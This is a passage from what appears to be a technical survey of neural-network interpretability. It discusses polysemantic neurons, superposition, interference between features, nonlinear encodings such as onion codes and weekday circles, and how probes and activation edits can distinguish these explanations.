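Researchers can also use a random rotation as a control. If the neuron axes are special, neurons should be easier to interpret than coordinates along random axes. In 2017, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of an image classifier and found that far fewer of the resulting coordinates matched a named concept.

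Gurnee and colleagues made a similar comparison for the compound words. They trained probes on single neurons and on single coordinates of the activations multiplied by a random matrix, then compared the best 50 of each. The neurons predicted the compound words better. This is evidence against the idea that training leaves the features in arbitrary directions relative to the neuron axes.

Polysemantic neurons in a basis that matters are not necessarily a sign that a network has too few neurons for its features. The argument that they are assumes that training, which has a reason to align features with neurons, will give each feature its own neuron if there are enough. Incidental polysemanticity is a counterexample. In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, colliding features lie exactly along a neuron axis, so its neurons would also do better than random directions, even though some of them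 are idle.

### Activating features together

The earlier formula for interference assumed that a decoder reads feature i along wᵢ, the direction along which the network writes it. Shi and colleagues allow any readout direction vᵢ and add a term for activity ξ that the features don't explain:

⟨vᵢ, h⟩ = ⟨vᵢ, wᵢ⟩fᵢ + [the sum over all other features j of ⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩fⱼ] + ⟨vᵢ, ξ⟩.

The first part is the signal and the second is the interference, or cross-talk. If the feature directions are perpendicular, setting vᵢ = wᵢ removes all the cross-talk. If there are more features than dimensions, and the features' values can vary freely, no choice of readout directions removes it for every feature.

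Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in two dimensions, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. The table compares readings of A with those from a layer where the directions are perpendicular. Each active feature has a value of 1, and C is inactive:

| Active features | Perpendicular directions | Overlapping, linear readout | Overlapping, readout with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
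| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If features A and B overlap, a linear readout of A shows an error even when only B is present. With a ReLU, the error appears only when A and B occur together, so researchers need to test the combination. Gurnee and colleagues call the first kind of error alternating interference and the second simultaneous interference. As independent features become rarer, simultaneous interference falls much faster than alternating interference.

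A researcher who studies only two features can miss the overlap. In this example, a readout of A perpendicular to B's direction would pick up nothing from B, but its cross-talk from C would double, from −0.5 to −1. The researcher therefore has to keep the readout directions fixed while testing A with many other features.

The effect of a single pair may also be too small to notice. If d features have directions of length 1, Shi and colleagues' lower bound on total overlap implies that the average squared overlap is at least

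(d − m) / (m(d − 1)).

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the mean squared overlap between features can be as low as about 0.0009, so a typical overlap could be as small as 0.03. One other active feature would then change the reading by about 3 per cent of a feature's full value. With 100 other active features whose contributions have random signs, the typical error would be about 30 per cent, so a test for interference is much more sensitive with many active features than with two.

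Some features never occur together in ordinary text. For example, "social security" and "prime factors" can't both end at the same token, so no token activates both features. Such features are also good candidates for superposition, because they never interfere by being active together. A researcher could add both directions to the activations, but the change in a linear readout would follow from the arithmetic, so the experiment would be informative only if it measured how later layers respond. Those layers would receive activations unlike any from training, which makes their response hard to interpret.

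Perpendicular features can also appear to interfere. Suppose the network rescales each activation vector to length 1, much as layer normalisation does. When feature A is active alone, its reading is 1. When a perpendicular feature of equal strength is also active, the vector has length √2 before rescaling, so A's reading falls to 0.71. A researcher can distinguish this effect from overlap by estimating ⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩ for many pairs and checking whether it predicts the size and sign of each error. Rescaling should reduce A's reading by about the same amount whichever perpendicular feature is added, while cross-talk should vary from feature to feature and sometimes increase the reading.

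If the errors match the predictions, the features are not perpendicular. They could still be fewer than the dimensions, as in an incidental collision.

### Do neurons form groups?

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with neurons that respond to several aspects of a task, such as what an animal sees and which choice it makes. They call this mixed selectivity, a term *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) uses interchangeably with polysemanticity. One way to study it is to compare the response profiles of many neurons, which list how strongly each neuron responds to each variable.

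A researcher can treat each neuron's profile as a direction, measure its angles to the most similar profiles, and compare these with the same measurements for randomly chosen directions. If the neurons form groups, their angles will be smaller than the random ones. Raposo and colleagues (2014) found no clear groups in the posterior parietal cortex of rats that made decisions based on sights and sounds. Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) did find groups in the rat orbitofrontal cortex.

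If the neurons' profiles form groups, the neuron axes matter, because a random rotation would spread the profiles evenly. But finding no groups doesn't distinguish rotation from superposition, because the profiles will also be evenly spread if a layer stores more features than it has neurons along random directions.

The modular addition network described earlier shows that the answer can depend on which features a researcher measures. Most of its neurons respond to only one of five frequencies, so a comparison across frequencies would find groups of neurons. But the neurons for a single frequency could mix its cosine and sine in almost any proportion, so a researcher who measured only those two features would find no groups.

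Experiments on animals also tend to involve far fewer task variables than neurons, so they are poorly suited to finding superposition by comparing the number of features with the number of neurons. Researchers have mainly used them to study what mixing is useful for. Shi and colleagues discuss Rigotti and colleagues (2013), who found that neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to nonlinear combinations of task variables. This gives the population's activity more dimensions, so a linear classifier can distinguish more combinations. Rotating the features would not do this, because it leaves the number of dimensions unchanged.

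Mixing can also make the variables harder to recover. Orhan and Ma (2015) modelled neurons that average their responses to two stimuli. In their simulations, averaging reduced accuracy more than a 50% cut in the strength of the neurons' responses did. The result resembles interference, but every stimulus in their model has a value on every trial, whereas the features in the toy models of superposition are usually inactive. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against treating all neurons with several responses as examples of the same phenomenon.

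### How common is each explanation?

Shi and colleagues' 2026 survey mentions rotated features, redundancy caused by noise in training, and superposition as explanations for polysemanticity. When they wrote it, nobody had measured how much each contributes in a trained model. An earlier review by Bereska and Gavves treats superposition as the working hypothesis, but this isn't an estimate of how much superposition contributes.

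Ait Hou and Hwa partly attempted such a breakdown by separating the effect of a shared word from that of a shared meaning. They corrected polysemanticity scores and also looked for the directions in which activations differ between a word and its synonyms. Removing 20 of these directions reduced the gap between same-word and same-meaning overlap by 37 to 51 per cent, and removing 50 reversed it. Much of the effect of a shared word therefore lies in a small part of the activation space.

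They describe the overlap that remains after accounting for shared words as genuine superposition, but their experiments don't establish this. Rotated features or an incidental collision could still make a neuron respond to two unrelated meanings with no word in common. To tell these explanations apart, they would have needed to estimate the feature directions and count the layer's features.

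## How can a feature be encoded nonlinearly, and what do its neurons look like?

With rotation, incidental mixing and superposition, each feature has its own direction, whether or not the directions overlap. A network could also store a feature without giving it its own direction. Its neurons might then respond to unrelated things even in a layer with more dimensions than features.

### What makes an encoding linear

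*Toy Models of Superposition* called a representation linear if its features correspond to directions. In a 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), edited by Adam Jermyn, Olah writes that this ran two claims together: that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He cares mostly about the second, which has two requirements:

- Addition: the network represents several features at once by adding their vectors.
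- Scaling: making a feature's vector longer makes the feature more intense but doesn't change its meaning.

A feature with one fixed direction meets both requirements, and a feature with several dimensions can too. Suppose a network represents colour in a plane, with the angle giving the hue and the length giving the vividness. Each hue has its own ray from the origin, and moving along a ray changes only the vividness. Olah counts this as linear. He considered a third requirement, that a linear function can approximately read a feature's intensity, but wasn't sure it belonged in the definition.

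A narrower definition is more useful for explaining single neurons. A feature is encoded nonlinearly if there is no fixed direction along which the amount of activation gives the feature's value. The hue is encoded nonlinearly by this definition because its value is an angle.

Whether an encoding is linear depends on the choice of features, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Neel Nanda gives an example in a comment published with their paper. Researchers had trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A probe with a hidden layer could read the colour of the piece on each square, but linear probes could not. Nanda found that a linear probe works if it detects whether each piece belongs to the player whose turn it is, instead of its colour.

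Let c be 1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one, and let p be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The network stores m = cp, which is 1 for the mover's own pieces, so the colour is c = mp. If both colours are equally common and each player is to move equally often, m and c have zero correlation, which explains the failure. A neuron that tracked m would respond to black pieces on some turns and white pieces on others, and would look polysemantic to anyone sorting its inputs by colour.

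### Different concepts at different activation levels

A single neuron could carry several concepts at different levels. Suppose its activation is 1 for poetry, 2 for dice and 3 for boats, and that the three are equally common and never occur together. The level identifies the concept, yet a linear probe for dice has an R² of zero, because the average activation for dice equals the overall average. Three ReLU neurons in the next layer could read the middle level:

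ReLU(h − 1) − 2 ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 3).

This equals 1 at h = 2 and 0 at h = 1 and h = 3. Someone who looked only at the examples that activate the original neuron most strongly would label it "boats", but would call it polysemantic after looking at its whole range of activations.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan et al., 2025) looked for this pattern in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, using texts with one label each, such as news stories about sport or business. Its "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's output vector, mostly in the next-to-last layer. For each neuron and label, the activations formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and different labels often had different averages. For one Llama neuron, technology texts with activations near the centre of their range were about microchips, while those near the upper edge also involved business.

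They then tried to erase one topic at a time. They either set a large share of the neurons to zero on every text or did so only when a neuron's activation fell within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for that topic. These are the losses of accuracy on four topics of news, in percentage points:

| Model | Erased topic, whole neurons | Erased topic, ranges only | Other topics, whole neurons | Other topics, ranges only |
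|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 27 | 26 | none | none |
| GPT-2 | 87 | 85 | 16 | 6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93 | 94 | 66 | 48 |

In GPT-2 and Llama, restricting the change to a range erased the topic about as well as an unrestricted change and did less damage to other topics. Zeroing ranges raised Llama's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 7.0 to 8.0, while unrestricted zeroing raised it to 12.8.

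However, the ranges can overlap heavily. In BERT, 86 per cent of comparisons between two encyclopedia topics showed an overlap below one quarter. In Llama, only 4 per cent of comparisons between two emotions did, and 42 per cent showed an overlap above three quarters. In GPT-2's early layers, the ranges mostly coincided.

These results show that activation levels carry information about the topic, but not that the models encode topics nonlinearly. Three linearly encoded features with weights of 1, 2 and 3 on a neuron would produce the same three levels as in the poetry, dice and boats example. Later layers could then use other neurons to tell the features apart, without picking out a range on this one. The erasure experiment doesn't show nonlinear encoding either, because zeroing a range spares the other topics whenever their activations tend to fall outside it, however later layers use the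 neuron. And since each text had a single label, the experiment couldn't test whether the contributions of two concepts add up when they occur together, as they should in a linear code.

### Packing two numbers into one

An appendix to *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a code that departs further from the linear picture. It stores two numbers x and y, each at least 0 and less than 1, in a single number t by rounding x down:

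t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z.

Here Z is a whole number and ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down. Take Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.62. Then Zx is 3.7, which rounds down to 3, and t = 3.62/10 = 0.362. To decode, multiply by 10 to get 3.62. The whole part shows that x lies between 0.3 and 0.4, so the best guess is 0.35, and the remainder is y. Some other cases:

| x | y | t | Decoded x | Decoded y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.362 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
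| 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.312 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.862 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.399 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.400 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

A neuron with activation t responds to both x and y, but much more strongly to x. If x and y are independent and uniformly distributed and Z = 10, a linear probe on t has an R² of 0.98 for x and only 1/Z² = 0.01 for y, even though the decoder recovers y exactly. The neuron would look like a slightly noisy detector of x, and a researcher would notice its response to y only by holding x fixed and varying y. The mixing is easier to see when Z is smaller. At Z = 3, the R² for y rises to 0.11.

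Unlike superposition in the toy models, this code doesn't need rare features. Keeping x and guessing y gives a total mean squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, and so does storing the average of the two. With exact rounding, this code gives 1/(12Z²), or about 0.009 at Z = 3. However, the code is sensitive to small changes in t. In the last two rows of the table, t differs by only 0.001, but y goes from one end of its range to the other.

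An ordinary network can't compute a sudden jump, but it can approximate one with a steep line. Elhage and colleagues calculated that the code still beats the two linear alternatives at Z = 3 when the steep parts have a width of 0.1, but they doubted that models use such codes widely. They estimated that encoding and decoding take about 12 neurons for each of the Z steps, so the code needs 36 neurons before it beats the alternatives. Gradient descent might also struggle to line up the steep parts in encoding and decoding. A model would have to unpack the numbers before doing most computations with them, so the code would most likely be used to save space in the residual stream across many layers. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to win out in large models, but said this was only intuition. They constructed the rounding code rather than finding it in a trained network.

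It also shows how thin the line between nonlinear encoding and superposition can be. Let q be x after rounding, so that q = 0.3 in the first row. Then

t = q + y/Z,

which is a linear encoding of q and y along one shared direction. The two directions overlap completely, and a suitable decoder recovers both values, so q and y meet both conditions of the geometric definition of superposition. But the recovery condition depends on which decoders are allowed, and Shi and colleagues distinguish four classes, from linear functions to any function at all. A single ReLU can't recover y, because y rises and drops back ten times as t increases. An unrestricted decoder can. The same neuron therefore holds a nonlinear encoding of x and y, or two features in superposition if q and y are the features and the decoder may be anything.

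### Position as magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a related code in gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one token at a time and update a vector called the hidden state. They trained the networks to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and repeat them in order. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 hidden units, represented each token by a vector whose direction depended only on the token and whose length marked its position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

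A two-neuron version works as follows. Token A has the direction (1, 0) and token B has (0, 1). The first position has a scale of 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes

(1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

The largest component is A, so the network outputs A and subtracts (1, 0), leaving (0.01, 0.1). B is now the largest, so the network outputs B and subtracts (0, 0.1), leaving (0.01, 0), which is A again. The decoder has to remove the tokens in this order because the earlier tokens have larger magnitudes and obscure the later ones.

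The first neuron responds when A is first, second or third. A researcher who treated these as three separate features would call the neuron polysemantic. In a larger network, where the tokens' directions can spread over many neurons, each neuron could also respond to several tokens.

This code passes Olah's addition test, because the state is a sum of one vector per token. It fails the scaling test, because multiplying the vector for "A is second" by ten turns it into "A is first" instead of making the original fact more intense. The onion code needs only 30 directions, at different scales, to represent the 270 combinations of 30 tokens and nine positions.

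GRUs with 512 or more units gave each position its own linear subspace, though Csordás and colleagues could also edit those networks as if they used an onion code. They suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers, where the residual stream is small relative to the number of features, but they didn't test this. An onion code suits a model that reads its memory in a fixed order, but would be much less useful to one that might need any item at any time.

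### A direction whose meaning depends on the region

So far the nonlinearity has been in how the activations store a value. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) starts from what later layers do with the activations. Each ReLU neuron divides its input space into a part where it is on and a part where it is off. Together, many neurons cut the space into many flat-sided regions called polytopes. Inside one region no neuron switches on or off, so the layers compute a single linear function plus a constant. The paper labels each region with a list of ones and zeros showing which neurons are on.

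In another region the same direction can have a different effect. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first has an activation a between 0 and 1, and the second has an activation b that is either 0 or 1 and indicates the context. Two neurons in the next layer compute

n₁ = ReLU(a − b) and n₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1).

| a | b | n₁ | n₂ | Neurons that are on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1, 0 |
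| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0, 1 |

If n₁ drives the network's outputs about poetry and n₂ its outputs about dice, then a stands for poetry in one context and dice in the other, so the first neuron fires for both. Poetry is a(1 − b) and dice is ab, so no fixed direction gives the value of either feature. If a is uniformly distributed and the two contexts are equally common, a linear probe for poetry can explain 80 per cent of the variance, while the single neuron n₁ computes it exactly.

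Scaling the activations can change their meaning too. The activations (0.4, 0.5) leave both later neurons off, but doubling them to (0.8, 1) turns on n₂. Black and colleagues scaled up one layer's activations in a real image classifier for a picture of a cougar, and the network classified it as a cheetah.

The example with a and b is constructed, but every ReLU network necessarily has regions, even if its features are all linear. Their existence therefore can't by itself show that a trained network gives one direction several meanings. Neighbouring regions differ in only a few neurons, and Black and colleagues expect them to compute similar functions, so a direction may keep its meaning across many regions. Superposition also relies on regions, since the two ReLUs that read two features from one dimension switch on at opposite sides of zero. The regions are still a reason to ask where a direction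 has a particular meaning, instead of assuming it has that meaning everywhere.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

A curve can produce some of the strangest-looking neurons. Number the days from k = 0 for Monday to k = 6 for Sunday, and place each day on a circle at the angle 2π·3k/7. The 3 is the frequency: going through the week once means going around the circle three times. A ReLU neuron that reads the horizontal coordinate has the activation ReLU(cos(2π·3k/7)):

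| Day | Angle in degrees | Horizontal coordinate | Vertical coordinate | ReLU neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Tuesday | 154 | −0.90 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 309 | 0.62 | −0.78 | 0.62 |
| Thursday | 103 | −0.22 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Friday | 257 | −0.22 | −0.97 | 0 |
| Saturday | 51 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Sunday | 206 | −0.90 | −0.43 | 0 |

The neuron fires for Monday, Wednesday and Saturday. No ordinary concept covers those three days, so a researcher would probably call the neuron polysemantic. A neuron reading the vertical coordinate would fire for Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. Yet both neurons respond to one variable in a regular way. Wednesday and Saturday are Monday's neighbours on this circle because each is two days away. At frequency 1, the first neuron would fire for Sunday, Monday and Tuesday instead, and a researcher might label it "around Monday".

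This plane can be described as holding a single cyclic variable, the day of the week. The variable needs two dimensions and has two, so there is no superposition. Its encoding is nonlinear by the narrower definition, because the vector's angle represents the day. Olah would still call the representation linear if lengthening the vector only made the day more intense.

The plane also fits a description in terms of seven features, one for each day. Each has a value of 1 on its own day and 0 otherwise, and its direction is the pair of coordinates in the table. The activation vector is then h = f₀w₀ + … + f₆w₆, exactly as in a linear encoding. The inner product of any two directions is 0.62, −0.22 or −0.90, so they all overlap. A ReLU can still recover each day. The reading along Monday's direction is 1 on Monday and at most 0.62 on any other day, so

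ReLU((⟨w₀, h⟩ − 0.62)/0.38)

is 1 on Monday and, apart from rounding, 0 on the rest. The same works for every day. A linear probe for Monday would explain only a third of the variance if the days were equally common. By the geometric definition these are seven features in superposition in two dimensions, a packing degree of 3.5.

Both descriptions give the same activations for every single day, so we can't use those activations to tell which is right. The descriptions differ on other inputs. If the features were truly separate, a text about both Monday and Thursday might activate both. Their vectors add up to (0.78, 0.97), which points exactly towards Saturday and is longer than Saturday's own vector, so the seven-feature code works only when one day is active at a time.

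Circles like this occur in trained networks, although the frequency of 3 is only an illustration. Engels, Michaud and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in language models, which use them for calendar arithmetic. Setlur's *feature manifolds* reports that Modell and colleagues recovered the weekday circle with a different method and found a similar two-dimensional arrangement for colour names. The modular addition networks described earlier also use circles.

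Olah suggests that continuity would be a reason to prefer the cyclic description. If a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence that it encodes a continuous variable rather than just seven separate points. On a circle at frequency 1, midnight would lie halfway between the two days. At frequency 3, a continuous path from Tuesday to Wednesday passes Sunday and then Friday, and midnight lies between those two. A researcher who expected midnight to lie next to Tuesday and Wednesday would wrongly conclude that the variable was not continuous.

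## What evidence would separate a nonlinear encoding from superposition?

A linear probe can fail to find a feature that the network encodes linearly, because the feature is in superposition with others, as in the earlier example of two features in one dimension. The network that Prieto and colleagues trained to compress Wikipedia text shows how common this can be. In a version with 800 dimensions, every word had its own fixed direction, so the encoding was linear by construction. A linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5. Another 4,073 words reached that threshold only with a nonlinear decoder, so someone who had only linear probes could have mistaken them for nonlinear encodings.

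The two explanations differ in how the network writes a feature, which is not the same as how a decoder reads it. If a feature has a fixed direction, turning it on changes the activations by

h(with feature i) − h(without it) = wᵢ,

whatever other features are active. In a nonlinear encoding, the change depends on the context or on the feature's starting value. Researchers can rarely test this directly, because changing one property of a text usually changes others too. Instead, they train more flexible probes or edit the activations.

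### Is the nonlinear probe doing the work itself?

A probe with a hidden layer can succeed where a linear probe fails, but the hidden layer may have computed the property itself. In the earlier example, a probe with a ReLU could likewise compute "both are present" from two separate features.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Since the tags are arbitrary, a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

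| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy on parts of speech by only 0.1 points but greatly increased the probe's ability to memorise. On a harder task, finding the word to which each word is grammatically attached, the nonlinear probe scored 92.3 per cent and the simpler one 89.0. But the nonlinear probe scored even higher on the random version of the task, at 93.0 per cent. When Hewitt and Liang used weight decay to limit both probes, the nonlinear one scored 90.5 per cent and the simpler one 91.0.

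*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make the task unnatural. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure includes the probe's complexity as well as its errors, and avoids the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

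A control also has to account for the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model when patched into a run where it answers directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes were still more likely to rank a successful case above an unsuccessful one, with an average difference in probability of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

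Controls like these can show that a probe relies on information in the activations, but they can't show that the encoding is nonlinear, because a selective nonlinear probe might be removing interference between superposed features. Low selectivity means that the probe is too flexible for its success to be very informative, not that the feature is absent.

### A flexible enough map can fit any network

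Editing the activations seems to help, because it tests whether the network uses the information. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. To look for nonlinear encodings, a researcher could replace the rotation with a more flexible invertible map.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if any map is allowed. They assumed, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations, that every output remains reachable from every layer, and that the network solves the task. Under these assumptions, a suitable map exists between any network and any algorithm for the task. Roughly, the activations identify the input, so a map can look up whatever the algorithm requires and return activations that produce the right output.

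They then tested maps that can be learned in practice. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm used one variable, the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, interventions on this variable worked perfectly in untrained Pythia language models with random weights. They also worked to some extent in fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task.

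For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results at every stage of training, even though the model only started to learn the task at around step 3,000. Linear maps followed the model's performance more closely. Sutter and colleagues thought this suggested a linear encoding but could not formalize the intuition. Linear maps also sometimes did better than the model, so they too can learn part of the task.

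Flexible maps can also hide real differences between layers. In a small network that compared two pairs of vectors, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with nonlinear maps.

However, the maps had low accuracy when the names in the test sentences differed from those in training. An edit is therefore more convincing if it works on new values and fails in an untrained network. Proposing a particular code in advance, with few adjustable parameters, instead of searching over all possible maps also helps.

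### Sequences that linear edits cannot change

Csordás and colleagues tested such a code in the recurrent networks described earlier, which read a sequence of tokens and then repeat it. They first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position. They learned a rotation, assigned the rotated coordinates to positions, and swapped the coordinates for about half the positions between two sequences. They counted an edit as successful only if the network's whole output matched the intended mixture of the two sequences. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, changing one token at a time.

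The third kind of edit was based on the onion code, in which magnitude marks position. They learned one vector per token and a scale for each position. To replace a token, they added the difference between the new and old vectors, multiplied by the scale:

| Hidden units | Position subspaces | Subspaces for pairs | Onion edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
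| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

All these networks could do the original task almost perfectly. In the smallest ones, linear edits did not work, but onion edits usually did. Their accuracy fell to 21 per cent without the learned scaling by position. The method for finding linear subspaces did find them in networks this small when they were trained without feeding each output token back in as the next input. Training this way prevents a network from removing tokens one by one.

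The last column shows that onion edits also worked on the largest networks, which store positions in separate subspaces, so their success alone doesn't identify an onion code. The learned scale could differ from one hidden unit to another, which may have let the edits imitate a linear code. Successful onion edits are stronger evidence of an onion code when linear edits fail.

The networks' gates, which control how much of each new token enters the hidden state, support the same conclusion. In a network with 1,024 units, different gates closed sharply at different positions. With 64 units, they all closed gradually and together, which would produce the shrinking magnitudes that the onion code relies on.

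On the 64-unit networks, neither a linear probe nor an ordinary nonlinear probe with a hidden layer could read the whole sequence at once. Probes that removed the tokens in order succeeded, including one designed for the onion code that reached 98 per cent accuracy. A nonlinear probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong kind of decoder.

The onion code is a clear counterexample to the idea that each feature has its own readable direction. Whether it also counts as superposition depends on which decoders we allow. An onion edit adds a vector that depends only on the position and on the old and new tokens, so if we treat "A is second" and "A is third" as separate features, the network writes each one linearly. But their directions are almost the same, whereas typical accounts of superposition assume small overlaps, and a decoder has to remove the larger features before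 it can read the smaller ones.

### Changing the day of the week

The circles in language models are harder to classify. Engels and colleagues tested whether models use them to answer questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 of these questions, one for each combination of seven starting days and seven durations, and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, while Llama answered 29 and 143.

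To change the starting day, they reduced the activations at the day's token to their top five principal components and trained a linear probe to place the days on a circle. They moved the original day's point to another day's point and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts, because the model might otherwise recover the original day from another part of the activations. In early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole layer with activations from a prompt about the new day.

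The plane is therefore enough for the calculation, but the probe needs a control. Seven average vectors, one per day, can differ in at most six dimensions. If five of those dimensions are available, a linear probe will on average explain five-sixths of the variance of any arrangement of the days, including a circle in the wrong order. For twelve months and five available dimensions, the average is five-elevenths.

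In some layers, the top two principal components already showed the days or months arranged in a circle without using a probe, which makes the circles harder to dismiss. The correct order of the days would also be unlikely by chance, because seven days can go around a circle in 360 different orders, ignoring the starting point and direction.

Engels and colleagues also found a weekday plane by grouping similar latents of a sparse autoencoder. They measured each edit by subtracting the new answer's score from the original answer's, so more negative numbers are better. At layer 8 of Mistral, the autoencoder's plane gave −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the plane from a probe trained on that layer. When they used the same planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's gave −2.32 and the probe's gave 0.03.

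They then moved the point across the plane, using 100 angles and distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. The answers suggested that Mistral reads the day from the angle. But seven separate features could produce a similar pattern. A decoder that projects the point onto seven evenly spaced directions and chooses the largest result will also choose the day with the nearest angle, at any distance from the centre.

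Representations of times between days don't distinguish the two explanations either. In layer 30, "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday. A continuous variable would predict this, but a model with separate features might also activate "Tuesday" slightly when a text mentions late Monday night.

### Circles can come from word co-occurrence

Prieto and colleagues offer another explanation for circles. In Wikipedia, January appears near February and December more often than near August. The correlations between the months are therefore cyclic, and principal component analysis arranges the months in a circle even when applied directly to the word counts. The months also formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions trained only to compress and reconstruct lists of words, a task that requires no calendar arithmetic.

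In this network, each month was still a separate feature with its own direction, and a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. The circle was only the most prominent part of their arrangement. If the activations had contained only the circle, and each text had mentioned one of twelve equally common months, a linear probe for a given month would have had an R² of only 2/11, or about 0.18. So a circle in the top two principal components doesn't show that the months are encoded only in that plane. A researcher should check whether the individual months can be read from the remaining dimensions.

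Prieto and colleagues distinguish between features that mark the presence of something, such as the word "January", and features that give the value of a quantity, such as a coordinate. Presence features can form a circle because of how they co-occur, but value features can form one without those correlations, since the cosine and sine of an angle trace a circle by definition. The cosine and sine are each encoded linearly, and the circle appears when we plot them together.

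They demonstrated this with two small networks, one for modular addition and one that judged the relative positions of American cities. Each pair of numbers or cities appeared only once, so co-occurrence could not explain the structure. In the second network, linear probes predicted the coordinates of cities they had not been trained on with an average R² of 0.98. This table shows how accurate the networks remained when Prieto and colleagues kept or removed the directions for the values:

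| Network | Unchanged | Only the value directions kept | Value directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative positions of cities | 97.9% | 93.2% | 22.4% |
| Modular addition | 100% | 94.0% | 3.1% |

Their proposed test is whether a curve matches the co-occurrence of the features. For weekdays and months in a language model, it is inconclusive because the words have cyclic correlations and the model can also use the circle for arithmetic. During training, the model may first arrange the words by their correlations and then learn to use that arrangement. GPT-2 has circles for days and months, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. Its circles could therefore reflect only the statistics of text.

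Changing the width of the network might help distinguish the two. In an experiment with twelve cyclically correlated features, a network with a ReLU arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it stored them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave them perpendicular directions. The months in the Wikipedia networks also became nearly perpendicular as the width increased. If a circle persists in wider networks and they still use it for a calculation, it is less likely to result from co-occurrence and a shortage of dimensions.

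### Moving along the curve and across it

Edits can separate the explanations if they produce activations for which the two make different predictions. Suppose a model must name the day two days after the one in the prompt, and a circle places the days in calendar order, 51 degrees apart. These are three possible edits:

| Edit | If the angle represents the day | If each day is a separate feature |
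|---|---|---|
| Fit a circle without using Wednesday, then insert the point where it should lie | The model answers Friday | There may be no response to Wednesday, unless correlations put its direction there |
| Average the full vectors for Monday and Thursday | The model weakly prefers Thursday or Friday | Wednesday and Saturday both become more likely |
| Remove Monday's direction from the vector for Tuesday | The answer shifts from Thursday towards Friday | The answer barely changes, if the directions overlap little |

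The second edit cuts across the circle. Monday is at 0 degrees and Thursday at 154, so their average lies at 77 degrees, between Tuesday and Wednesday, but only 0.22 of the radius from the centre. A model that uses the angle should behave as if the day were between Tuesday and Wednesday. If Monday and Thursday are separate features, both should be partly active.

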